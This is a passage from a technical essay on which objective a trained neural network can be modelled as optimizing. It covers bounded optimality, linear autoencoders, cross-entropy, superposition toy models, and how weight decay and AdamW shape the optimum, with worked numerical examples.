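Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $V$ is the expected value, over the environments $\mathbf{E}$, of what the machine does when it runs program $l$. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules, including the clock. That program is bounded-optimal even if it doesn't play perfect chess.

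In a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the machine and the weights to the program. Bounded optimality is not trivial, because it compares every program the machine can run, however unlikely anyone is to write it. If Russell and Subramanian had also fixed the programmer, the working hours and the first draft, the resulting program would have been optimal only because there were no alternatives. Their approach would therefore not count the seed, the optimizer or the number of training steps as constraints on the network, though these may explain why training missed the best weights. The derived optimum can then be far from anything that training finds. This was not a problem for Russell and Subramanian, who wanted a standard for designers to aim at and were not predicting what an existing process would produce.

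The similar rule "fix only what the designer chose" works less well. The designer chooses the optimizer, the number of steps and the seed as well as the architecture, so the rule allows as constraints everything that the triviality argument requires. Restricting the rule to deliberate choices doesn't help, since a seed has the same effect on the weights whether or not somebody picked it carefully. The rule also leaves out constraints that nobody chose, such as a bug that stops one layer from updating.

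Russell and Subramanian's results also show that the best program can depend on whether a resource limit is treated as a constraint or as a penalty. One of their examples is a machine that reads the addresses on letters, for which a more accurate reading procedure may take longer. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program runs the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second carries a penalty $c$, it runs the procedure with the largest $q-ct$, where $q$ is the expected reward and $t$ the running time. In one of their calculations, three procedures have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the five-second procedure is best. With a penalty per second, it is never the only best choice. The seven-second procedure is best if $c$ is less than 0.1, and the two-second one is best if $c$ is greater, although $q-ct$ is then negative for all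 three. Capping the size of a network's weights and penalizing their size can lead to different optimal networks in the same way.

### Constraints that fit the behaviour

Psychologists have argued about this problem because they can seldom look up the constraints on a mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human thinking. In simplified notation, a person's mental strategy $h$ should maximize

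$$\mathbb{E}[u(h)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(h)]$$

over the strategies that the person's brain can carry out. Here $u$ is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental resources spent on it. Limits therefore enter both the feasible set and the objective. Taking the first acceptable option without looking at the rest seems irrational if looking is free, but it can be the best strategy when information is costly.

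In this method, the modeller describes the problem the mind has to solve, assumes which strategies are available and what resources each requires, derives the best strategy, and compares it with behaviour. If the two differ significantly, the modeller revises the description of the problem or the assumed limits, and repeats the analysis.

In *The importance of constraints on constraints*, a commentary on the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) objected that nothing restricts what may count as a constraint. Modelers may assume that people economize on time when making decisions, on storage when remembering, and on communicative effort when using language. They warned that this freedom may lead to overfitting and "just-so" theorizing. Bates and colleagues preferred to use one constraint everywhere, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry. For visual working memory, this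 is roughly how much of the original image a person can reconstruct from the remembered one. A person with little capacity might remember that the picture showed a boy eating an apple, but not the details.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that mental limits differ in kind. A shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and channel capacity describes how much a representation can hold, not how much computation someone can do with it. They also denied that their method lets modellers invent constraints freely, since each constraint must have empirical grounding or be tested empirically.

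This is the right demand, but individual models still have to meet it. The method adds two degrees of freedom to a rational model: the available resources and their costs. The same reply presents these as an advantage because they can help to explain how people differ with age or mental illness. If a modeller adjusts the costs until each group's behaviour comes out as optimal, the fit is weak evidence that the behaviour is optimal. It would be stronger evidence if the costs had been measured in a separate task.

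Lieder and Griffiths also defend assuming that people use their resources well in order to infer what those resources are. Poor performance may come from a poor strategy or from scarce resources, and the assumption lets a researcher tell them apart. A resource limit inferred this way cannot then serve as evidence that the behaviour is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths don't claim that it can, since they use optimality to search for mechanisms and agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational. They also accept that an analysis may end with a mismatch between the optimal model and behaviour, provided that the modeller has made a reasonable attempt to represent the known limits. In quick perceptual judgements, for example, people gather more evidence before deciding than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

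Changing the environment can help test a postulated limit because, as Ma and Woodford pointed out in another commentary on the article, a hard limit and a rising penalty predict different responses. Suppose the rewards for all three address-reading procedures double. Under the six-second deadline, the five-second procedure remains the best. With a penalty of 0.15 per second, the best choice switches from the two-second procedure to the seven-second one. Similarly, doubling a network's training loss leaves the best weights unchanged if their size is capped, but generally changes them if their size is penalized.

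### Which facts to fix across runs

Requiring constraints to be measured independently excludes less for networks than it does in psychology. It excludes anything the modeller reads off the trained weights, such as the assumption in *Spectral Superposition* that the network uses its full capacity. But the seed, the order of the data and the planned number of steps are all known before training starts, so a modeller could fix all of them without looking at the outcome and still have a trivial model.

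Treating only what all the runs share as a constraint rules out the seed when it varies between runs, much as global constraints in biology are those common to every individual in the comparison. The modeller must also say what the model is meant to explain, because that determines which runs to compare. If the question is why networks trained in a certain way use sine waves, the relevant runs have different seeds, so no particular seed can be a constraint. But if the question is why one transformer ended up with its five frequencies, there is only one run, and the rule excludes nothing. Answering that question requires explaining how the run unfolded, and an optimality model is probably the wrong tool for it.

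The modeller has to choose the set of runs before seeing the results. Otherwise one could keep only the runs in which a neuron froze and then treat the starting weights that cause freezing as a shared constraint. If every run uses sine waves, that would also qualify as a shared constraint, although it is the thing to be explained. Independent measurement prevents this second mistake. The two rules work best together, with a fact held fixed if it is the same in all the runs under study and can be established without looking at the trained weights.

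Even so, the optimizer and the number of steps can pass both tests. If the modeller fixes them, along with the distribution of starting weights, the feasible set contains one endpoint for each possible combination of starting weights and data order. The derived optimum is then the best of these endpoints, which may be quite different from where a typical run ends. It is usually better to predict the typical endpoint, or to find an objective that summarizes the effect of the training procedure, as distance from the starting weights does for the two-weight network.

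### How a hard task narrows the solutions

Cao and Yamins argue that a sufficiently demanding task narrows the possible mechanisms by itself, so we can get a definite prediction without fixing more facts. They wanted to explain why networks trained to recognize objects in photographs predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of the primate brain, even without training on brain recordings. They propose that few mechanisms can do the task well, so evolution and computer vision arrived at similar ones. They call the general idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions the *contravariance principle*.

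Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B, which is why they call the principle a tautology. For example, getting every addition problem right is harder in this sense than getting the training problems right.

Cao and Yamins's definition doesn't fully support the argument. They illustrate the definition by comparing sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two geometric shapes apart on a grey background. Sorting photographs is harder in any ordinary sense, but a network that does it may have no output for the two shapes, so the definition doesn't strictly apply. A smaller set of solutions can also contain very different ones. Cao and Yamins say that whether a particular task is demanding enough to force similar solutions is an empirical question.

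They distinguish four situations. In the *unique* case, only one evolutionary path could have led to a solution. In the *convergent* case, separate lineages reach similar solutions because all solutions have to be similar. In the *contingent* case, very different solutions were possible but evolution produced only one, and in the *multiple* case, it produced several. One should expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain only in the unique and convergent cases. Observing a single solution does not rule out the contingent case. Retraining a network from new seeds is a partial check, but the runs might agree because they share an optimizer and an initialization scheme, not because of the task.

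The argument therefore requires that the task restrict the solutions more tightly than history and development do, and that the network and the brain have similar enough tasks and resources. The prediction also has to be hard to get right by accident. As evidence that it was hard, Cao and Yamins report that several alternatives predicted the neurons significantly less well, including non-optimized networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area. The comparison with non-optimized networks is the most relevant here because it helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

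Cao and Yamins advise against studying the simplest version of a task, because simple tasks have many spurious solutions. Modular addition is a very simple task, but they also suggest a remedy: make the network just large enough to do it. The network that Morwani and colleagues trained, for example, was too narrow to hold the lookup table. The limit on width therefore explains part of what a modeller might credit to the objective. To find out how much, one would have to train networks wide enough to hold the table and see whether they still use sine waves.

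## Taking the training loss alone as the objective

The simplest objective is the *unregularized loss*, which is the training loss with nothing added. Two networks with the same loss are then equally good, however different their weights, so this objective gives a precise prediction only when few networks can reach the lowest loss. For modular addition, it gives almost no reason to expect the sine waves rather than the lookup table if the network is wide enough to implement either.

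### The linear autoencoder

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The linear version has no activation function. An encoder matrix $W_1$ turns the input into $k$ hidden numbers, the *hidden code*, and a decoder matrix $W_2$ turns the code back into an approximation of the input. If the columns of $X$ are the training examples, with their mean subtracted, the loss is

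$$\|X-W_2W_1X\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

Baldi and Hornik (1989) worked out the whole shape of this loss in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. The best network depends on the *principal directions* of the data. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variation along a direction, $s$, is the sum of the examples' squared coordinates along it. If the principal directions all have different, positive values of $s$, the best network keeps the part of each input that lies in the subspace spanned by the first $k$ directions and loses the rest.

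Suppose there are three directions with $s=4$, $2$ and $0.5$, and two hidden units. The best network keeps the first two directions, for a loss of 0.5. Keeping the first and third gives a loss of 2, and keeping the second and third gives 4. These last two choices are stationary points, but at each one some small change in the weights would lower the loss. Baldi and Hornik proved that the same holds for every stationary point that is not a global minimum. Gradient descent could in principle stall at such a point, though Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice.

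This is a definite prediction about the map from input to output, but the prediction about the weights is much weaker. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$(W_2C)(C^{-1}W_1)=W_2W_1,$$

so the encoder can scramble the hidden code in any reversible way as long as the decoder unscrambles it. With a single input and a single hidden unit, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both reproduce the input perfectly. With $k$ hidden units, the set of best networks has $k^2$ dimensions. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to arrive at a fairly random-looking $C$. They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations, in which the hidden units seemed to share the work evenly, had not revealed the connection with principal components. Anyone who had predicted one hidden unit per principal direction would have been wrong, and nothing in the unregularized loss supports that prediction.

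Even the prediction about the map depends on the layer being narrow. With three hidden units in the example above, the best network copies every input exactly. It would do so for any data that vary in all three directions, so the values 4, 2 and 0.5 no longer affect the map.

### The same network with a penalty

Minimizing the unregularized loss of a linear autoencoder does not identify the individual principal directions, because any invertible change of the encoded representation does equally well. A 2018 paper by Plaut nevertheless stated a theorem that these directions can be recovered from the trained decoder, and its experiments agreed. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), whose analysis of the penalized loss began with this discrepancy, report in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the training code included an L2 penalty, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.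 The experiments were right for the penalized loss, but the theorem was about the unpenalized one, and Plaut retracted it after corresponding with them.

The objective with the penalty is

$$\|X-W_2W_1X\|^2+\lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\right).$$

Its effect is easiest to see along a single principal direction. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the encoder and decoder weights for that direction, and let the *gain* $g=w_1w_2$ be the fraction of the input that reaches the output. The reconstruction error is $s(1-g)^2$. Of all the pairs of weights with product $g$, the pair with $w_1=w_2$ has the smallest penalty, $2\lambda g$. The best gain therefore minimizes

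$$s(1-g)^2+2\lambda g,$$

which gives $g=1-\lambda/s$ if $s$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, the direction with $s=4$ has a gain of 3/4 and the direction with $s=2$ has a gain of 1/2. The direction with $s=0.5$ disappears, even if the network has a third hidden unit to spare.

The penalty also removes much of the freedom in the weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder must be the transpose of the decoder at every stationary point. The best networks then differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden code. For ten hidden units, assuming all ten carry a principal direction, this reduces the set of best networks from 100 dimensions to 45. The gains now differ between directions, so the decoder stretches some more than others, which reveals the principal directions, but a single hidden unit can still respond to a mixture of them. *Regularized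 linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) studies unequal penalties for different hidden units. These also remove the freedom to rotate, since mixing a lightly penalized unit with a heavily penalized one changes the total penalty.

Kunin and colleagues tested three objectives on synthetic data with 20 principal directions and ten hidden units. Only the objective with separate penalties on the two layers made the encoder match the transposed decoder. The measured gains matched the predicted curves for many values of $\lambda$. Their third objective penalized the product $W_2W_1$ instead of the two matrices separately. With $\lambda=1$, its predicted gains for our two directions are 4/5 and 2/3. Any invertible change of the hidden code leaves the value of this objective unchanged. Saying only that the objective has an L2 penalty is therefore not enough to determine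 what the weights should look like.

The gains of 3/4 and 1/2 also depend on how one normalizes the loss. They assume that the squared error is summed over the examples and that the penalty has no factor of one half. If the loss were averaged over 100 examples instead, the values of $s$ would shrink to 0.04 and 0.02, and the same $\lambda=1$ would eliminate both directions. With a penalty of $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$, the gains would be 7/8 and 3/4. The unregularized optimum does not depend on these choices, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum.

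### Cross-entropy without a minimum

In the linear autoencoder, the unregularized loss has at least one best solution. Cross-entropy often has none, as in modular addition. Call the training data *separable* for a given network if some setting of the weights gives the correct answer a higher score than every wrong answer, on every example. With two possible answers, an example on which the correct answer leads by $z$ contributes

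$$\log(1+e^{-z})$$

to the loss. This is about 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.0067 for a lead of 5 and 0.000045 for a lead of 10.

Suppose a classifier with two weights outputs yes when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and no when it is negative. It is trained on two inputs, $(2,1)$ with the correct answer yes and $(-2,-1)$ with the correct answer no. The correct answer's lead is $2w_1+w_2$ on both examples. Any weights that make this lead positive classify both examples correctly, and doubling those weights doubles the lead and lowers the loss. The loss can't reach zero with finite weights, only approach it, so there is no global minimum to derive. The loss also doesn't determine the direction of the weights. Large multiples of $(1,0)$ and of $(0,1)$ both bring it as close to zero as we like, but for a new input such as $(1,-3)$, the first classifier outputs yes and the second outputs no.

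The training loss has a minimum again when the data are contradictory. Suppose the training set consists of the input $(2,1)$ four times, with the answer yes three times and no once. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives yes a probability of 3/4, which requires $2w_1+w_2=\log 3$, or about 1.10. Every pair of weights on this line attains the minimum.

A modeller with separable data therefore needs a target other than the minimizer of the plain cross-entropy. Adding a weight penalty or capping the size of the weights ensures that a minimum exists. The modeller can also study the direction in which the weights grow as training continues, which under certain conditions is the direction with the largest margin.

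### The training sample and the distribution behind it

The average in the loss can run over the $T$ training examples or over the distribution behind them. If $\ell(w,x)$ is the loss of a network with weights $w$ on example $x$, these two averages, the *sample loss* and the *expected loss*, are

$$\hat L(w)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(w,x_t),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(w,x)\right].$$

The results on linear autoencoders are about the loss on the training sample. Without a penalty, it makes no difference whether one sums or averages this loss over the examples. The principal directions are those of the training examples, which may differ from those of the distribution. Any three examples lie in a plane through the origin once we subtract their mean, so two hidden units can reconstruct them perfectly. The error on a new input depends on its distance from that plane, as Baldi and Hornik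 point out, and may be large.

Derivations for the toy model of superposition generally use the expected loss. Elhage and colleagues write their loss as a sum over inputs, but replace the sum with an integral over the input distribution when they analyse it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) writes the usual objective as an expectation. The expected loss suits training runs that draw new examples at every step, because these runs have no fixed training set and each batch gives an estimate of the expected loss's gradient. In their main experiments, for example, Guo and colleagues drew 10,000 new examples at each of 30,000 steps, or 300 million in all.

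A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, trained the same kind of model on the average loss over $T$ examples, using all of them at each of its 50,000 updates. The sample loss is the right objective for that experiment, and the solution that minimizes it can differ from the one that minimizes the expected loss when $T$ is small and the features are sparse. Suppose that each feature is active in 5% of examples and the sample contains 20 examples. The probability that a given feature never appears in the sample is then $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Storing a feature that never appears may lower the expected loss but cannot lower the sample loss, so a network that ignores it has not failed to optimize its training loss.

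### What limited capacity adds

The superposition model shows how much the plain loss can predict when a network is short of space. The stated objective of Elhage and colleagues is

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $x'_i$ is its reconstruction and $I_i$ is its importance. In one experiment, with 20 features and five dimensions, they set $I_i=0.7^i$, so an error on the first feature costs almost 900 times as much as an equal error on the last. If the model had 20 dimensions, it could reconstruct everything perfectly and these importances would have no effect on the best solution. With five dimensions it has to sacrifice something, and the objective determines what.

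Elhage and colleagues explain why sparse features favour superposition by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, almost all inputs have either none or one. Inputs with none only penalize positive biases. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, and with the biases set to zero, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2,$$

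where $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of failing to represent features, and the second is the cost of interference between them. For a linear model, the formula is the same without the ReLU.

In the earlier case of two equally important features in one dimension, storing only the first gives a loss of 1 in either model. Storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of 2 in the linear model, because each feature produces a false reading of $-1$ for the other. The ReLU turns that reading into zero, so the same arrangement gives zero loss in the ReLU model. No choice of weights gives a loss below 1 in the linear model. The prediction of superposition thus follows from the training loss, the ReLU and the shortage of dimensions, without any preference for small weights.

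The objective still doesn't determine $W$ completely. The reconstruction depends on $W$ only through $W^TW$, so rotating all the stored directions together doesn't change the loss. When five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, for example, the pentagon can point in any direction. Tying the weights limits this freedom to rotations and reflections. It thus removes some of the freedom that the penalty removed in the linear autoencoder, but without reducing the gains. If the encoder and decoder have separate matrices, every invertible change of the code becomes possible again. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes earlier work on a model of that kind. When the model was large, the product of the two matrices still had equal entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere that averaged zero. It therefore makes sense to compare the derivation with the network through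 this product, since the separate matrices can look quite different in two equally good solutions.

The superposition model also lacks the convenient loss surface of the linear autoencoder. *Demonstrating Superposition*, a blog post about rebuilding the model in C, describes a run with 32 features in two dimensions, each feature slightly less important than the one before. Features 0 to 4 formed a pentagon. Feature 7 then joined them to make a hexagon, ahead of the more important features 5 and 6. The post suggests that 5 and 6 happened to start next to more important features, which were harder to displace. The run ended in a solution that was not the best under the stated loss, so the global minimum can be a poor prediction of a single run even when the objective is right.

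### Whether the code trained on the stated loss

The retraction of Plaut's theorem is a reason to check the code behind the superposition model too. Elhage and colleagues state a loss with no penalty, but *Demonstrating Superposition* reports that their example code used an optimizer with weight decay. The post doesn't name the optimizer or give the strength of the decay.

The original code plausibly used AdamW at its default weight decay, though this is unconfirmed. AdamW is a variant of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients. AdamW also shrinks the weights separately. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, *AdamW* has a default decay of 0.01, so a researcher can train with weight decay without setting it. Two later papers on the superposition model report using AdamW with this decay, but neither is evidence of what the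 original code did. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) used it to train the version with five features and two dimensions, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the same optimizer and decay.

If the blog post is right, the stated and trained objectives differed, at least for the figures that the example code produces. Elhage and colleagues say that the code reproduces the introductory figure, which includes the pentagon, and a few others, so the paper's other experiments may not have used weight decay. Adding a squared penalty to the stated loss would not correct it exactly, because weight decay and such a penalty are not equivalent in optimizers such as Adam, as *AdamW and Super-convergence is now the fastest way to train neural nets* (2018) explains.

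The main result doesn't depend on the weight decay of 0.01, whatever its effect in a short run. The C version produced the pentagon in about 10,000 batches, using plain gradient descent with the penalty switched off. Guo and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay and still found superposition, so their trained networks are a fair test of a derivation from the plain loss. Strong decay could change the result. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that a toy model with small weight decay represented nearly all of its features, while one with large decay represented only about as many as it had dimensions.

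## Adding weight decay to the objective

If a training run uses weight decay, the objective should usually include the size of the weights. The *penalized objective* is

$$L(w)+\lambda\,\|w\|^r,$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\|w\|$ is a norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the usual L2 penalty, $\|w\|^r$ is the sum of the squared weights.

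With this penalty, the two-weight classifier has an optimum, which it lacked under cross-entropy alone. The correct answer's lead on each of its two training examples is $2w_1+w_2$. Of all the weights that produce a given lead, the smallest are a multiple of $(2,1)$, so the optimal weights point in that direction for every $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, they are about $(1.64,0.82)$ and give each correct answer a probability of 98%. With $\lambda=1$, they are about $(0.31,0.16)$ and the probability is 69%.

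### From a penalty on weights to a cost on functions

As in the linear autoencoder, different weights can compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight, for example, doesn't change what it contributes. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the *representation cost* of a function $f$ as the lowest penalty among all the weights that compute it:

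$$R(f)=\inf_{w:\,f_w=f}\|w\|^2.$$

Minimizing the loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$ over weights gives the same result as minimizing the loss plus $\lambda R(f)$ over the functions that the network can compute, where $R(f)$ is the smallest $\|w\|^2$ among all weights that compute $f$. $R(f)$ depends on the architecture, so the same penalty on the weights can favour different functions in different networks.

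Suppose that two weights $a$ and $b$ act one after the other, so that their combined effect is $w=ab$. As with the encoder and decoder weights of the linear autoencoder, $a^2+b^2$ is lowest when the two have the same size, and it is then $2|w|$. A squared penalty on the two weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product. With $L$ factors, the lowest cost is

$$L\,|w|^{2/L}.$$

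For $w=4$, a single weight has a weight decay penalty of 16. Two factors can produce the same value as $1\times4$, with a penalty of 17, or as $2\times2$, with a penalty of 8. Three equal factors of about 1.59 have a total penalty of 7.56.

The exponent determines whether the network does better to spread an effect over several paths or to concentrate it in one. Suppose two parallel paths must have a combined effect of 4:

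| Factors in each path | Cost of 4 and 0 | Cost of 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 9.52 |

Spreading the weight across both paths gives a smaller penalty when each path has one factor, while concentrating it on one path does so when each has three. The tie for two factors disappears if one path is more useful. If the first path counts double, so that $2w_1+w_2=4$, the penalty is smallest at $(1.6,0.8)$ for single weights and at $(2,0)$ for two-factor paths. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives the general version for a network in which each input passes through its own pair of weights. Squared decay on both layers turns the training problem into the LASSO, a standard regression method that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and typically sets many of them to zero.

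The same argument applies to each neuron in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A neuron with input weights $u$ and output weight $v$ adds at least $2|v|\,\|u\|$ to the penalty, so the penalty favours functions that need few distinct neurons. It doesn't determine how many neurons the network uses, because two identical neurons that each produce half the output add as much to the penalty as one neuron that produces all of it.

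A different norm can change this prediction. In the modular addition network that Morwani and colleagues analysed, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Eight identical neurons can therefore replace one if each has weights half as large. The sum of the neurons' squared sizes then doubles, but the sum of their cubed sizes stays the same. Morwani and colleagues used a norm based on these cubes, so concentrating the output in fewer neurons doesn't lower it, whereas it would lower an L2 penalty. Their result that the best network uses every frequency therefore may not hold for a network trained with an L2 penalty.

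Greater width can lower the weight-decay penalty needed to compute a function, because a wider network has more ways to compute it, but only up to a point. Ongie and Parhi proved that, for losses such as squared error and a penalty that excludes the biases, a ReLU network trained on $N$ examples needs at most $N^2$ neurons per hidden layer to reach the lowest penalized loss. A narrower network may have a different optimum, because its width is a constraint.

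### How the optimum moves with $\lambda$

Suppose a network has to produce the output 4 from the input 1, with squared error as the loss. Its output $w$ is a product of $L$ weights, so it minimizes

$$(4-w)^2+\lambda L\,|w|^{2/L}.$$

The best output depends on both $\lambda$ and the number of factors:

| $\lambda$ | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
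| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

None of these networks fits the example exactly, and the error grows with $\lambda$. A single weight never reaches zero. With two factors, the best output is $4-\lambda$ until it reaches zero at $\lambda=4$. With three, it falls gradually to 2 and then jumps to zero when $\lambda$ passes about 2.52. Beyond that point the best network outputs zero for every input, so a modeller has no structure to compare with that of a trained network. In a larger network, weight decay can remove weak features while leaving strong ones, as it removed the third direction in the linear autoencoder.

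Anyone making a prediction from the penalized objective therefore has to state $\lambda$ and how the code scales the loss. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which fully connected networks were trained on a regression dataset with weight decay of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and zero. The layers' weights aligned with their input features at $10^{-3}$ but not at the other three settings, so knowing only that a network was "trained with weight decay" would not be enough to predict this alignment.

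Some predictions hold for any positive $\lambda$. For the two-factor network, setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $\lambda a=b(4-ab)$, and multiplying by $a$ gives $\lambda a^2=ab(4-ab)$. The same steps for $b$ give the same right-hand side, so $a^2=b^2$. A similar argument shows that in a ReLU network without biases, every layer has the same total squared weight. This balance holds at every stationary point, not only at the global minimum. Weights that don't affect the loss must also be zero, because only the penalty acts on them.

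The modeller also has to say which parameters the penalty covers. Consider a ReLU neuron with one input, $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux+b)$. It adds a kink to the function at $x_0=-b/u$, where the slope changes by $|uv|$. If the penalty leaves out the bias $b$, the lowest cost of the kink is $2|uv|$ wherever it is. If the penalty includes the bias, the cost is

$$2|uv|\sqrt{1+x_0^2},$$

so a kink at 3 costs more than three times as much as an equal kink at 0. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) derives this weighting for general functions of one variable and shows that it favours functions with a small number of neurons. Without the penalty on the biases, the objective has no particular preference for such functions. With it, even shifting all the inputs by a constant can change which function is best.

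### When decay favours low rank

The counterpart of sparsity for a weight matrix is low rank. A matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by some amount, called a *singular value*, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank matrix responds to only a few combinations of its inputs.

In a linear network with $L$ layers, the penalty formula for products applies to each singular value of the product of the layers' weight matrices. If these values are 4 and 1, the lowest penalty, averaged over the layers, is $4^{2/L}+1$, which is 5 for two layers and 2.32 for ten. Ongie and Parhi note that this average approaches the rank, here 2, as the number of layers grows. In a deep linear network, a small nonzero singular value therefore adds almost as much to the penalty as a large one, and the penalty falls most when some singular values are reduced to zero.

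This effect requires a product of matrices. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that weight decay on a single matrix multiplies all its singular values by the same factor, so by itself it doesn't favour low rank. They replaced it with a rule that subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value, and trained LLaMA-type language models with up to 500 million parameters. If they allowed the validation loss to rise by 4%, they could compress the largest model by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay. Transformers contain products of matrices, for instance in their attention layers, and ordinary decay may still favour low rank there. Andriianov and colleagues compressed each matrix separately, so their comparison doesn't test this.

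With nonlinear layers, the relationship between a function's weight decay penalty and the singular values of the individual matrices is less simple. One tractable case is a network with several linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) shows that the extra linear layers reduce the penalty for low-rank input weights, so weight decay favors functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs.

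In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) bound how far each weight matrix can be from low rank in fully connected networks with several nonlinear layers. At a stationary point of the penalized objective, the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel, so each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank at most one to this gradient, so if the training set contains only $K$ distinct examples, no layer can have a rank above $K$. If the examples form $K$ tight clusters, each layer must be close to a matrix of rank $K$ or less. The bound on the distance is proportional to the variation within the clusters, measured at an earlier layer, and inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

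To test this, Zangrando and colleagues trained four-layer networks on artificial data with ten classes, varying the spread of each class and $\lambda$. When the classes were tight enough, all the weight matrices had a rank of essentially ten, and stronger decay brought them closer to it. The bound applies to any stationary point, so it is more useful than a result about global minima alone. But its constant depends on the trained weights, so a modeller can't calculate it before training. The bound also rules nothing out if the number of clusters exceeds the width of the layer. They separately prove that the best network collapses each class to a single point inside the network, which is known as deep neural collapse. That result holds only with further constraints and no penalty on the first layer.

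*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the settings of this result and several others on weight decay and rank as idealized. These results make low rank a reasonable prediction for a network with several layers and clustered data, but not for every network trained with weight decay.

### AdamW and a limit on the largest weight

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If the loss contains an L2 penalty, as we have assumed so far, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large loss gradients shrink relatively little. AdamW applies weight decay separately, so the decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

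Without noise, an Adam step eventually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. In the earlier example of a single weight $w$ with a target of 4, the loss pushes the weight up by about $\eta$ per step and AdamW's decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda w$. The two cancel at $w=1/\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$ the weight stops at 1. With $\lambda=0.2$ they would cancel at 5, which is beyond the target, so the weight reaches 4 and doesn't shrink. The L2 penalty gives 2 and 3.33 for the same values of $\lambda$. Multiplying the loss by ten moves the L2 optimum at $\lambda=1$ from 2 to 3.64 but leaves the AdamW result at 1.

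Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version of this result. If AdamW converges while using all the training data at every step, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|w_i|\le\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, though it need not be the best solution. Here the conditions require every weight either to have a zero loss gradient or to be at the limit, where moving it further out would reduce the loss. If the loss is convex, the KKT point is also a global minimum of the constrained problem. The proof requires a differentiable loss, a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over all steps is infinite, and $\beta_1$ (the memory of the gradient average) no larger than $\beta_2$ (the memory of the squared-gradient average). Gronich and Vardi (2026)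 note in *Watch Your Step* that the result is for smooth models, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks.

This constrained problem lacks most of the preferences we derived from the L2 penalty. Suppose $\lambda=0.25$, so no weight may exceed 4. A two-factor network can then produce 4 as $1\times4$, $2\times2$ or $4\times1$, and all three are equally good. The constrained problem therefore gives no reason to expect balanced layers, nor sparse solutions if the limit also allows non-sparse ones.

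With PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, the limit on each weight is 100. The toy model of superposition can store its features with weights of about 1, so the limit would not affect that solution. So if the original code used AdamW with this default, the unregularized loss might still be a better objective than the loss with an L2 penalty. The theorem doesn't settle this, because the model was trained on random batches for a limited time.

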